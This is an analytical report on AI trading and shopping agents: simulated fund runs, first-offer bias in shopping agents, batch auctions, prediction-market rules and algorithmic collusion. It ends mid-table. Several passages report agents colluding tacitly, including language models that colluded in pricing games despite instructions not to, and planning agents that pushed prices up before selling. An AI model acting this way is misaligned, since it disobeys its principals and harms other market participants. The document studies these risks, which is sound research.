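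Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has become more specific about AI risks over time. In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by Les Commons. On 11 November 2026 he gave a speech that the Bank lists as *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his view that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

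Traders who might lose their jobs to these agents are less worried. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they don't expect autonomous trading agents soon. They have an interest in saying so, but Breeden's account of current use largely agrees with theirs. So does *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026), which reports that nearly half of the firms in one survey use generative AI.

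A Cambridge survey reported by Reuters (Seers, 2026) gives a higher figure. In it, 52% of finance firms said they already used agentic AI, though this covers far more than trading. Alexander and Xiao (2026) also caution in *An agentic bank?* that such claims lack a clear definition.

The traders' reasons are the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships. Neither is a limit on what AI can do, so their forecast depends on how long firms remain cautious. The forecast also concerns professional trading desks, while a run on a fund could begin with ordinary investors. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, 62% of whom used AI tools for investment decisions. If many of them ask similar models whether to leave a fund, they could all leave on the same day, even if each places the order personally.

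### From the simulations to real funds

The ECB experiment is good evidence that the type of AI matters, since agents with the same goal in the same game behaved very differently. It is much weaker evidence about how often real funds would suffer runs, because a real fund has a mix of investors, including people who rarely look at their savings.

The Q-learners' behaviour also depends on their training. A company would train its algorithm in a simulation rather than let it learn about defaults by repeatedly losing clients' money. How readily the algorithm withdrew would then depend partly on how often the simulated fund defaulted.

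The language models had less information than a real investor would. An agent that can read the news and see how much money has already left a fund may find it easier to predict what others will do, which could make it either less or more likely to withdraw. The models have also changed since these experiments first appeared in *Ex Machina* (2025). The evidence about their expectations comes from their written reasoning, which Kohli notes does not always reliably explain why a trading agent acted.

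Anand and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers could help limit such runs, but they do not report testing one. Their experiment measures how many investors leave rather than how fast, so it cannot show whether AI agents would spend money to get out first.

### Rules that change the reward for leaving

A pause in redemptions can reduce a fund's loss by giving it time to sell its assets at better prices. If the fund reopens on the same terms, investors still gain by withdrawing first. Two other rules change that gain. The table applies each rule to the ten-investor fund, assuming the fund still gets only 80 cents on the dollar after a pause.

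| Rule | If four leave, each leaver gets | If four leave, each who stays has | If all ten try to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price, first come, first served | $10 | $8.33 | Eight get $10 and two get nothing |
| The same, after a pause | $10, but later | $8.33 | Eight get $10 and two get nothing |
| Equal shares if the cash runs out | $10 | $8.33 | All get $8 |
| Leavers pay the cost of selling | $8 | $10 | All get $8 |

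Equal shares remove the reward for withdrawing before others who also withdraw, as a batch auction does for orders that arrive in the same interval. But four investors who leave still harm the six who stay, so investors still have a reason to run.

Making investors who leave pay the cost of selling also deals with that problem. An investor who stays keeps $10 of assets no matter how many others leave, and will have $11 after a year if the assets gain 10%. Leaving brings only $8, so the investor no longer has to guess what others will do. Some funds already use a version of this called swing pricing, which lowers the price they pay on days when many people redeem.

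The fund has to estimate the cost correctly. Suppose it charges 20% but can sell its assets for only 70 cents on the dollar. If four investors leave, each one who stays has $9.05 left, compared with $7.14 without the charge, but leaving early still has some advantage. If investors expect the charge to rise, they also have a reason to leave before it does.

An exit charge should work better on the language models than on the Q-learners. In theory, it removes the uncertainty about other investors that led the language models to make different choices. The Q-learners ran because staying had sometimes paid them nothing, and a charge does not change that. In the earlier example, if a charge cut the payoff from redeeming from 8 to 6, one default would no longer make the agent redeem, but two in a row would. The firm that trains such an agent could correct the mistake more directly by showing it,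 each time it redeems, what it would have earned by staying.

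## Simulated shopping agents: the first offer wins

Microsoft researchers built a shopping simulation in which language models bought from other language models without real money. Sellers gained by replying first because the buyers usually accepted the first offer they received, whereas investors in a fund run gain by leaving first because of the fund's terms. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) call the buyers' tendency first-proposal bias and warn that it could start an arms race for response speed.

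### How the marketplace works

Each customer and business has its own agent. A customer's agent can search for businesses, send them messages, check for replies and pay. A business's agent answers questions and sends offers that list items and prices. The customer's agent decides what to search for, whom to contact and which offer to accept.

The researchers invented the customers and the businesses. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, for example a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

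An order that includes everything the customer asked for is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order is worth nothing. If a meal costs $15 on average, getting everything they asked for is worth $30 to the customer, so one who pays $13 gains $17. A customer who pays $13 at a restaurant without the live music they wanted loses $13. The study measures consumer welfare as the sum of these gains and losses. Each customer's agent had the average price and instructions to meet every requirement as cheaply as possible.

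Bansal and colleagues tested models from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5), and several smaller open models. When the marketplace gave agents the three best matches for each request, the strongest models came close to the highest possible welfare.

The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and even worse when the search returned more results. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini contacted more than a hundred, but welfare still fell. Bansal and colleagues suspect that when agents contact many unsuitable businesses, they get more poor offers early on and accept them.

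### The test for first-proposal bias

The researchers tested separately for two kinds of bias. In the first test, they varied the order of three identical businesses in the search results. The leading models chose each position about equally often, but one small model, Qwen3-4B, preferred the business listed third.

The second test was about the order in which offers arrived. The table combines rates from Microsoft's post about the study, *Magentic Marketplace*, with the mildest case in the paper.

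| Buyer's model | Chose first offer | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 (contractors) | 60% | – | 13.3% |

The paper's headline figure for the advantage of replying first is 10- to 30-fold, but for GPT-4.1 the first offer's advantage over the third is only about 4.5-fold.

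The larger ratios are also imprecise. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made about 15 purchases. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer 14 times and the third once. If it had chosen the first 13 times and the third twice, the ratio would have been 6.5 instead of 14. The evidence for the bias itself is stronger. GPT-4.1 chose the first offer nine times out of 15, and a buyer picking at random among three offers would have only about a 3% chance of choosing the first at least that often.

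For a seller deciding whether to pay for speed, the number of extra sales matters more than the ratio of first-place to third-place sales. Suppose a restaurant earns $5 per sale and competes with two others for 100 customers. At GPT-4.1's rates, moving from third to first raises its sales from about 13 to 60, which is worth $233. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates, the same move is worth $433. GPT-4.1's ratio is a third as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the restaurant's gain is more than half as large.

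Bansal and colleagues do not say whether the three offers were identical, as the businesses in the first test were. If they were, the buyers lost nothing by taking the first one. The result would show that the agents did not wait, but not how much better a later offer would have to be to win. Showing that speed beats quality would require a test in which the later offers are better.

### The buyer's habit and the exchange's rule

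An order book's rules reward the fastest sniper, but Magentic Marketplace has no such rule. A buyer's agent can read one offer, check for others and then decide which to pay for.

Even an order book ranks offers by price first and arrival time second. A buyer that takes the first acceptable offer ignores cheaper offers that arrive later. If the buyer in the example accepts any price below the meal's $30 value, the fastest restaurant could charge $29.

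However, buyers can fix this problem themselves. A buyer that starts comparing offers gets better deals whatever other buyers do, whereas a trading firm that stops paying for speed loses races to its rivals.

Bansal and colleagues infer a speed race from the buyers' behaviour, but they did not observe one. The sellers in their study could not buy faster connections, and neither sellers nor buyers learned from earlier sales. The inference is reasonable, since a business that noticed the pattern would want to reply sooner, but how much it would spend depends on what speed costs and how many customers use such agents.

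Taking the first suitable offer can also make sense. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) studies buyers who know each firm's price but must pay to check whether it meets their needs. Their best strategy is to rank the firms by price, chance of success and cost of checking, then buy from the first one that passes.

Suppose a customer has found a suitable caterer for $60, and another charges $50 but has only a one-in-ten chance of being suitable. Checking the second caterer would save $1 on average, so it isn't worthwhile if it costs $2, but it is if an AI agent can do it for ten cents. Lucier and colleagues' buyer also chooses which firm to check first, whereas a buyer that takes the first offer buys from whichever seller responds fastest.

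### Later evidence on stopping early

No one appears to have published a repeat of the first-proposal test with 2026 models, or a study that varies how quickly sellers reply to those models. The closest evidence concerns the order of products on a page.

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) sent AI agents to nine simulated online marketplaces to buy the one product that best met a customer's request. Agents from five model families bought that product 78.6% of the time in neutral shops. When the shops used common sales tactics, such as sponsored placement and late disclosure of costs, the rate fell to 17.3%.

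In one experiment, the researchers moved an inferior product to a sponsored place near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Being near the top therefore changed how the agents judged the product as well as whether they saw it.

More reasoning helped in a shop with about 70 products per task. With the sales tactics on, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. But in a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages, the same model at high effort found the best product in 90% of attempts without the tactics and in none of 50 attempts with them, because it stopped on the first page every time. So newer models can still stop searching too early, though these results don't show how long they would wait for another seller's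 reply.

Models do much better when they see a few options together. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) asked 28 models to choose between two or three hotels and repeated each choice with the hotels in a different order. Five models, all small or weak, picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23 took the hotels' features into account, though some still leaned towards one position.

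In Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4o took the first offer to arrive every time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) found a smaller bias when the model saw two products together, with GPT-4o choosing the first 56.3% of the time. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that much of first-proposal bias comes from agents not waiting to see the alternatives.

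### Holding offers until a deadline

A platform could therefore collect offers until a deadline and show them to the buyer together, in random order. It could instead require the buyer to collect a minimum number of offers before paying.

Suppose three restaurants offer the same meal. The first replies after one second and asks $14, the second after four seconds and asks $13, and the third after nine seconds and asks $11. The table shows what a buyer pays under each rule, depending on whether it compares the offers or takes the first one on the list.

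| Rule | Wait | Price if the buyer compares | Price if it takes the first on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first offer | 1 second | – | $14 |
| Five-second deadline, random order | 5 seconds | $13 | $13.50 on average |
| Ten-second deadline, random order | 10 seconds | $11 | $12.67 on average |
| At least two offers, in order of arrival | 4 seconds | $13 | $14 |
| At least three offers, in order of arrival | 9 seconds | $11 | $14 |

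The deadline works like a frequent batch auction, except that the ten seconds can start when each customer makes a request. Every seller then has the full ten seconds to reply, so replying faster helps only a seller that would otherwise miss the deadline.

The order of the list should be random because some bias remains even when buyers see all the offers. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also found that a product's position on the page can significantly affect whether AI shoppers choose it. Buecheler and colleagues measured this advantage by raising the price of the first-listed product until the model chose it only half the time. First place was worth at most 3.2% of the price with price-sensitive models, 14% with GPT-4o mini and more than 80% with two weaker models. A random order prevents sellers from winning first place through speed or payment, but the two weaker models would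 still often overpay.

The platform should also hide each seller's offer from the others until the deadline. Otherwise, a seller could wait to see its rivals' prices and undercut them by a cent. Early offers can also anchor later ones. In the trading experiments in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer had this effect even on offers from the other side of the market.

If sellers may revise their offers before the deadline, the deadline should be late enough for the offers to settle. *The Effects of Latency on a Progressive Second-Price Auction* (2025) simulated 50 pairs of bidding programs that valued the goods identically, with one program in each pair 17 times slower than the other. Once the bids had settled, the difference in speed no longer mattered.

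The most obvious drawback of a deadline is the wait. Kellogg Insight's *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts* (2026) reports that in millions of eBay negotiations, buyers were less likely to buy the longer sellers took to respond. Those buyers were people, who may lose interest sooner than software does. Still, someone using an AI agent to order lunch might object to waiting several minutes.

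Sellers also have to keep their offers open. Holding an offer for ten seconds costs a restaurant almost nothing, but a firm that rents out computing power might turn away another customer in that time, or find that the market price has risen. It would then charge more to cover that risk, just as trading firms widen their spreads to cover losses from sniping.

### Requiring several offers

If a rule requires a minimum number of offers, the buyer can choose as soon as enough arrive. But if the rule requires three offers and only two businesses can supply the order, the purchase never happens, so the rule also needs a time limit.

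It also doesn't fully end the race, because if many restaurants could fill the order, they would compete to be among the first three. A company could run three agents under different names and supply all three offers itself. And a buyer that collects three offers may still choose the first, as the last column of the table shows.

A higher minimum would make it harder to exclude slower sellers but would require more messages and a longer wait. Welfare also fell when agents had more search results, which is another reason to keep the minimum small.

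No published study appears to have tested the deadline or the minimum with AI buyers. Magentic Marketplace is open source, so researchers could use it to make later offers better and measure how often buyers choose them, with and without each rule. They could also apply Buecheler and colleagues' method by raising the first offer's price until buyers accept it only half the time. The price difference would show how much speed is worth to a seller. To test for a race, they would also need to let sellers pay to reply faster.

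### Training buyers to compare

More evidence supports changing the buying agent. Li and colleagues wrote a procedure that has an agent fix the customer's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying. In the shop with 88 pages, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from zero to 80%. It helped a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, much less. On a set of easier tasks, that model succeeded only 4.2% of the time with the procedure, and 22.9% after training on examples of agents that followed it.

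Training has also helped AI sellers with a similar problem. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent negotiated with several buyers at once but had too few messages to bargain fully with each. Standard models tended to fixate on early high bids instead of finding out who could pay most. A model trained with the profit on each deal as its reward learned to question buyers before concentrating on one. It earned more than leading general-purpose models, even with buyers whose negotiating styles were new to it.

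Given these results, training could plausibly reduce first-proposal bias, but neither study tested offers that arrive at different times. An agent might learn to search every page of a shop and still accept the first offer it receives. Comparing offers also takes more computation, and developers have to repeat the training for each new model.

A platform cannot make every customer use a well-trained agent either. Suppose 80 of the 100 customers in the earlier restaurant example had agents that compared offers, and the other 20 had agents that always took the first one. The fastest restaurant would still win those 20 sales, worth $100, so the restaurants would still have some reason to race.

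## Simulated prediction markets: batch clearing with AI traders

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, usually $1, if a stated event happens. A contract's price works as an estimate of the event's probability, so a price of 70 cents on a $1 contract suggests a 70% chance.

In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated AI traders in a prediction market without real money and compared continuous trading with batch clearing. They wrote down their hypotheses before running the simulations and also reported the ones that failed.

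### Ten slow traders and twenty agents

Each simulated world had up to 60 contracts, each on whether a particular dataset would be released by day 12. Ten of the 30 participants used strong agents, which correctly combined public news with any private information their owners had. Ten used weak agents, which misread some of the news and counted repeated reports as new evidence. The other ten were slow traders, who had only private information and traded in 30% of the time steps. An automated dealer traded with everyone and raised its price as participants bought.

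Under continuous trading, the agents acted before the slow traders in every step. Under batching, the market cleared all orders once per step at a single price. No agent could pay to become faster than another, so the simulation tests whether batching protects slow traders, not whether it stops a speed race among agents.

Chen and colleagues judged each rule by a score that mainly measures how much trading improved the forecast. For each contract, they subtracted the squared error of the final price from the squared error of the starting estimate. Suppose the starting estimate is 50%, the final price is 80 cents and the event happens. The squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04, so the contract adds 0.21 to the score. If the price had ended at 30 cents, it would have subtracted 0.24. The score also falls by 0.5 for every contract the market settles wrongly. Traders' profits do not count towards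 the score.

| Effect of batching | Simple agents, 40 worlds | Claude agents, six worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Market score | Rose from 2.53 to 4.69 | Rose by 1.09 ± 0.27 |
| Slow traders' average profit | Rose from −3.4 to +9.2 | Changed by −0.83 ± 0.63 |

With simple agents, batching turned the slow traders' losses into gains and brought prices closer to the best estimate that the evidence allowed. This agrees with findings from Taiwan, where individual investors lost more in smaller companies' shares after batching ended. Without slow traders, all the agents traded at the same speed, so the two rules gave the same results.

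### Why Claude agents changed the result

For the second version, Chen and colleagues wrote the evidence as short news items and had two of Anthropic's language models read them. Claude Sonnet was the strong agent and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the weak one. Each model gave a probability for each of 180 contracts on each of the 12 days. The simulation then traded on those probabilities under both rules.

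Because the probabilities were the same each time, any difference in the results comes from the rule, not from random variation in the models' answers. However, the models never placed orders themselves and could not adapt to the rule, so the experiment shows how batching works with Claude's forecasts but not what Claude would learn to do in a batch auction.

Batching improved the score in all six worlds but no longer helped the slow traders. The results were similar when the news included repeated reports. The score rose by 1.03 and slow traders' profit fell by 0.72.

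Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of protection to Claude's more moderate beliefs. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents when good news arrives. If the agents are confident and buy until the price reaches 80 cents, a slow trader who also wants to buy pays about 80. In a batch, everyone would pay the same price, somewhere between 50 and 80 cents. But if the agents stop buying at 55 cents, the slow trader pays only about five cents extra for coming last, so sharing a price saves very little.

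This explains why the benefit disappeared, but not why slow traders did slightly worse. That may be chance, since this part used only six worlds and Chen and colleagues call it a pilot. They also chose every parameter, so even the larger results for simple agents indicate only the direction of the effect in a real market, not its size.

Some real markets already use batches in ways that suit slow participants. Chen and colleagues cite Feeding America, a network of food banks that holds daily rounds of sealed bids so that food banks without staff to watch an auction can still compete. They also cite Euronext Amsterdam, where investors have moved from the order book to the closing auction. The order book's share of trading in large companies, excluding firms that trade for themselves, fell from 65% in 2020 to under 45% in 2025. Investors may have moved to avoid fast traders, but index funds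 also need the closing price.

### Delays and fees in live prediction markets

Operators of real prediction markets have tried delays and fees against fast bots while keeping the continuous order book. Their rules apply equally to AI agents and ordinary trading programs.

Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, offers contracts on whether bitcoin's price will go up or down over the next few minutes. Quotes go out of date whenever bitcoin moves on another exchange, which lets bots snipe them. Polymarket delays only orders that would trade immediately, as Cboe EDGA proposed to do for shares. According to Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026), the delay on crypto contracts fell from 250 milliseconds to 50 on 17 August and rose to 150 on 4 September. The reversal suggests that Polymarket is still looking for the right length.

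A delay of this kind can give bots a new advantage if they can cancel orders during it. A bot can send an order to buy, watch bitcoin for a quarter of a second and cancel if the price falls. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reports that Polymarket closed this loophole on 5 June by making delayed orders impossible to cancel.

Delays on sports contracts are longer. Polymarket lists a one-second delay. Crypto.com holds customers' sports orders for three seconds but exempts market makers, the firms that post quotes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025). ShareCafe reports that Crypto.com said the change "supports liquidity and fairness", and that its competitor Kalshi had also proposed order delays.

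These delays are long enough to matter, since Yang (2026) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets* that pricing errors in basketball contracts lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. Batching in the simulation put slow traders on equal terms with agents, but these delays protect the firms that post quotes. At Crypto.com, for example, an ordinary customer has to wait while a professional firm changes its price.

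Polymarket also charges a fee to anyone who trades against a waiting quote. For *C* contracts at price *p*, Polymarket sets it at

*C* × rate × *p* × (1 − *p*).

At the current rate of 0.05 for short bitcoin contracts, the fee on 100 contracts is $1.25 when they trade at 50 cents each and $0.45 when they trade at 90 cents. The formula makes the fee highest near even odds, where fast bots had been most active. When Polymarket introduced fees on 15-minute crypto contracts in January 2026, they reached about 3.15% of the price, more than the bots' typical profit margin, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*. Budish had expected a tax on trades would have to be large to affect a speed race, and this fee may have been large enough.

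Polymarket also began keeping some of the fees, so it earns money from the race, like an exchange that sells fast connections. For the first three days it gave all of the fees to the traders who posted quotes, then it cut their share to 20%. In July it raised the rate for sports from 0.03 to 0.05 and lowered the quoting traders' share from 25% to 15%. Dune, a blockchain data company, puts the fees at $24 million in three months.

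In August 2026, Polymarket began settling its short crypto contracts on an average price, taken over 60 seconds for the five-minute contracts, instead of the price at a single moment. The last second now counts for only a sixtieth of the final figure in those contracts, so seeing the last price first is less valuable.

### Learning to bid low

The theory of batching assumes that traders undercut one another, but learning agents may settle on prices that suit them all. Economists call this tacit collusion if it happens without agreement or communication.

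Some evidence of this comes from real markets, where Assad and colleagues found that German petrol stations' profit margins rose after the stations adopted automated pricing. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models colluded in pricing games even when instructed not to. But most of the detailed evidence comes from simulations of Q-learners, the trial-and-error algorithms that withdrew from the fund in the ECB experiment.

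*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) compares first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, with second-price auctions like Arbitrum's. Two Q-learners bid for an item worth 1 to each of them, choosing from 19 possible bids between 0.05 and 0.95. In theory, both should bid 0.95 in either format. The main comparison used 1,000 runs of a million auctions each.

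| Auction format | What bidders learn afterwards | Price at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Whether they won | 0.95 |
| First-price | Whether they won | 0.24 on average |
| First-price | The lowest bid that would have won | About 0.90 |

The learners reached low bids in the first-price auction without planning to punish each other or keeping a record of past bids. Suppose both bid 0.30, so each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One then raises its bid to 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other earns nothing, so it tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each wins half the time again but earns only 0.325 on average. They still estimate that bidding 0.30 earns more, so they gradually return to it.

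In a second-price auction, the bidder that moves up pays its rival's bid and gains nothing by coming back down, so bids keep rising.

Disclosure changed the result because it let the learners update their estimates for bids they had not made. When the rival bids 0.35, a learner that knows this can work out that 0.30 would have earned nothing. Its estimate for 0.30 falls, so it has no reason to return to that bid. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions to the first-price format.

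*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) shows that the effect of the auction format depends on the bidding algorithm. In the paper's 2026 version, the format made almost no difference to Q-learners that valued the item equally. First-price auctions raised less money with more sophisticated learners, but more with programs that spread a fixed budget over many auctions, as advertisers' do. A rule that makes one kind of agent compete could therefore make another kind compete less.

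Adding bidders had a more consistent effect, raising prices in all six of Rawat's experiments. Among the learners, the number of bidders mattered more than the auction format or the details of the algorithm. Attracting more competitors therefore looks like a safer remedy than choosing a format. But ten copies of the same model may not compete like ten independent bidders, since they may share the model's errors, as Aldridge points out.

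### AI speculators that hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies collusion among Q-learning speculators in a simulated financial market. Each speculator has some information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily on it, the price moves quickly and they reduce one another's profits, so they would earn more by colluding to trade less.

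The learners earned more than competing traders would when random trading by others, or noise, was low or high, but not when it was moderate. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, attributes the two results to different mechanisms. With little noise, the learners discovered that heavy trading pushed the price past a threshold and led the others to trade heavily too, so they held back. With a lot of noise, they gave up on heavy trading after a few bad results, much as the Q-learners in the fund experiment gave up on staying. In both cases, the market became less liquid and its prices contained less information.

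In a follow-up paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou and colleagues gave the speculators some ability to plan. After good news, these agents bought together until the price rose above the asset's value, then sold to investors who buy whatever is going up. Collusion can therefore destabilize prices as well as make trading more expensive. Batching might not prevent this, because the agents profit from how the price moves over many periods, not from acting first within one.

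Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets because AI agents, unlike people, do not know when they are in an experiment. That may be true of Q-learners, but a simulated market can still differ from a real one in important ways. Rawat's results also suggest that findings about one type of algorithm may not apply to another.

### Do regular batches help agents collude?

Collusion is easier when the same few traders meet often and can see what the others did, according to economic research that Rawat cites. Batch auctions seem to provide these conditions. In Budish and colleagues' design, the same agents could meet every tenth of a second and would see all the orders after each auction.

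But an order book lets agents respond even faster. Suppose two agents quote the same wide spread and split investors' orders equally. If one improves its quote in an order book, the other can match it before the next investor arrives, so the first agent gains almost nothing by undercutting. In a batch auction, quotes stay hidden until the auction, so an agent that undercuts the other wins every order in that batch.

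The incentive to undercut is still weak. If each agent was earning 1 per batch, one that undercuts earns almost 2 once, but if its rival retaliates and eliminates both agents' profits, it earns nothing in later batches. An agent that plans even a few seconds ahead would keep the spread wide. Regular batches therefore probably make collusion slightly harder than an order book does, without preventing it. No study appears to have compared the two directly with learning agents.

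Agents that learn only from live trading would learn more slowly if auctions were further apart. Banchio and Skrzypacz's runs lasted a million auctions, which would take just over four trading days at ten auctions per second but about 50 years at one every five minutes. Agents that had already learned to collude in simulation would not need that time.

The single price in a batch auction gives only partial protection. When many orders arrive, the auction works somewhat like a second-price auction, because most orders fill at a price set by another order. But when one investor wants a few shares, the best quote sets the price and its owner receives what it asked for, as in a first-price auction. Two learners that post quotes could then settle on wide spreads, as the bidders settled on low bids.

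Disclosure can help or hurt, depending on what the agents remember. A simple learner needs to know which price would have won, and it can roughly infer this from the auction's clearing price. An agent with a memory could use the full list of orders to find out who undercut it and retaliate. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that disclosure could backfire with such agents, for instance by helping bidders take turns winning, but they did not test this. Publishing the price and total volume while keeping individual orders private seems the best compromise, although an agent with only one rival could still work out what that rival did.

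Even this would not stop the strategy that Dou and colleagues found in quiet markets, because their learners needed only the price to decide when to retaliate, and a market cannot keep its price secret. Competition authorities would also struggle to act against such agents, because authorities usually look for communication or intent and the learners had neither. Goldstein suggests that regulators may have to change that approach for markets where algorithms trade.

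## Computing power and negotiation: proposals for markets run by agents

AI agents need computing power, data and network capacity, and they may have to compete with one another for them. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to buy these resources from each other and to negotiate for their users far faster than people could. Their September 2025 paper describes markets that barely exist yet and reports no experiments of its own, so it can help readers decide which rules to test but cannot show how well any of them would work.

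### High-frequency negotiation

Suppose two people's AI assistants want to book the same holiday flat for the same dates. In Tomašev and colleagues' version of this example, the assistants bargain, and one gives way in return for payment in a currency that agents use among themselves. The assistant that gave way can later spend that money on a request its user cares about more.

If most people had such assistants, users would want theirs to negotiate faster and faster to get the best deals. Tomašev and colleagues call this high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading. They think some of it would be useful, because some of the extra computing power would go into working out what people want and finding agreements. Unlike a second cable from Chicago to New York, which carries the same prices as the first, an extra round of offers can produce a deal that both sides prefer.

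They worry more about inequality. They cite early experiments in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Frequent dealing would multiply this advantage. An agent that does 1% better on $10 deals gains ten cents on each, or $100 over a thousand deals, which its owner could use to buy an even better agent. A rule against racing would not fix this, because a stronger negotiator can also win at a slow pace.

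Bargaining does not remove the reward for speed either. Suppose the first user values the flat at $40 more than the next-best choice, and the second user values it at $100 more. If the owner accepts the first booking and the first user's agent books first, the second user's agent has to pay between $40 and $100 to get the flat. If the second user's agent books first, it pays the other agent nothing. The user who values the flat most gets it in both cases, but being first is worth at least $40 to either agent. To end the race, the owner would have to stop accepting the first booking, for example by collecting bids until a deadline.

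### Equal budgets and separate currencies

Tomašev and colleagues propose allocating shared resources through auctions based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would receive the same amount of an agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, datasets, specialised tools and places at the front of a queue. Ideally, no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

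If each auction stays open long enough for every agent to bid, arriving first brings no advantage. An auction for places in a queue leaves priority as valuable as before, as on Arbitrum, but giving every user the same budget of credits stops a rich user from buying all of it. If each user has 100 credits a day and a priority slot costs 30, nobody can buy more than three a day. The operator can also reissue the same credits the next day, so bidding does not use them up.

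Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets do not make agents equally capable. A better agent may bid more cleverly or get more work out of the same machine. Users could also create false identities to collect extra credits. Someone with nine false identities would have 1,000 credits instead of 100, so the scheme would need proof that each account belongs to a different person. Tomašev and colleagues mention iris scans and networks in which verified people vouch for one another.

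A separate currency for the agents would also help contain a crash. In this proposal, a market of agents is called a sandbox, and its permeability is how much events inside it affect the rest of the economy, and vice versa. Limits on exchanging the agents' currency for dollars would make the sandbox less permeable, so a collapse in its prices would do less damage outside.

Such limits would reduce racing only if they made winning less valuable. An operator might spend almost $100 on faster hardware to win a prize of 100 credits that converts into $100, but would spend less than $10 if the prize converted into $10. But credits that buy computing power are valuable even if nobody can exchange them for dollars, because they save their owner the price of that computing power. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, and point out that no single operator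 controls permeability because it depends on the choices of everyone involved.

Their last line of defence is a kind of circuit breaker for individual agents. Monitoring programs would temporarily freeze a faulty agent or hold a suspicious transaction, and people would review the hardest cases. Like other circuit breakers, this does not change the everyday reward for speed. A false alarm that freezes an agent for a few seconds also makes it lose whatever it was racing for. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised trials before wider use, for instance in managing a university campus's energy grid.

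### An auction that penalises early bids

In *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks*, Alqithami (2026) designed an auction for network capacity or computing time that is meant to correct for some bidders being further away than others. Alqithami calls it the Lorentz-Invariant Auction and borrows vocabulary from relativity, but running one requires only measurements of ordinary network delays.

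The auctioneer announces a clearing time in advance. All bids that arrive by then compete with one another, whenever their owners sent them, and later ones are out. If the clearing time is 50 milliseconds away, a bidder whose messages take 75 milliseconds cannot take part. The auctioneer then works out how early each bid arrived, δ, and gives it a score of

bid × e^(−λδ),

where λ sets the size of the penalty for arriving early. The highest score wins, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won with the same arrival time.

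In Alqithami's example, λ is 0.05 per millisecond. A nearby bidder offers 100, but its bid arrives 10 milliseconds early, which reduces its score to about 60.7. A distant bidder offers 120 and its bid arrives exactly on time, so its score stays at 120. The distant bidder wins and pays about 60.7. An auctioneer that accepted the first bid would have sold to the nearby bidder, who values the item less. An ordinary second-price auction at the clearing time would also have chosen the distant bidder, but at a price of 100. In this example, the distant bidder wins because the auctioneer waits for the second bid, and the penalty only lowers the price.

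In a frequent batch auction, a bid's arrival time within the interval doesn't matter. Alqithami's design penalizes early arrival, and a large penalty can make the wrong bidders win. In another of Alqithami's examples, four bidders compete for two identical items under the same large penalty. The last column of the table shows the scores recalculated with the much smaller penalty used in most of the paper's tests.

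| Bidder | Bid | Milliseconds early | Score, λ = 0.05 | Score, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 60.7 | 99.0 |
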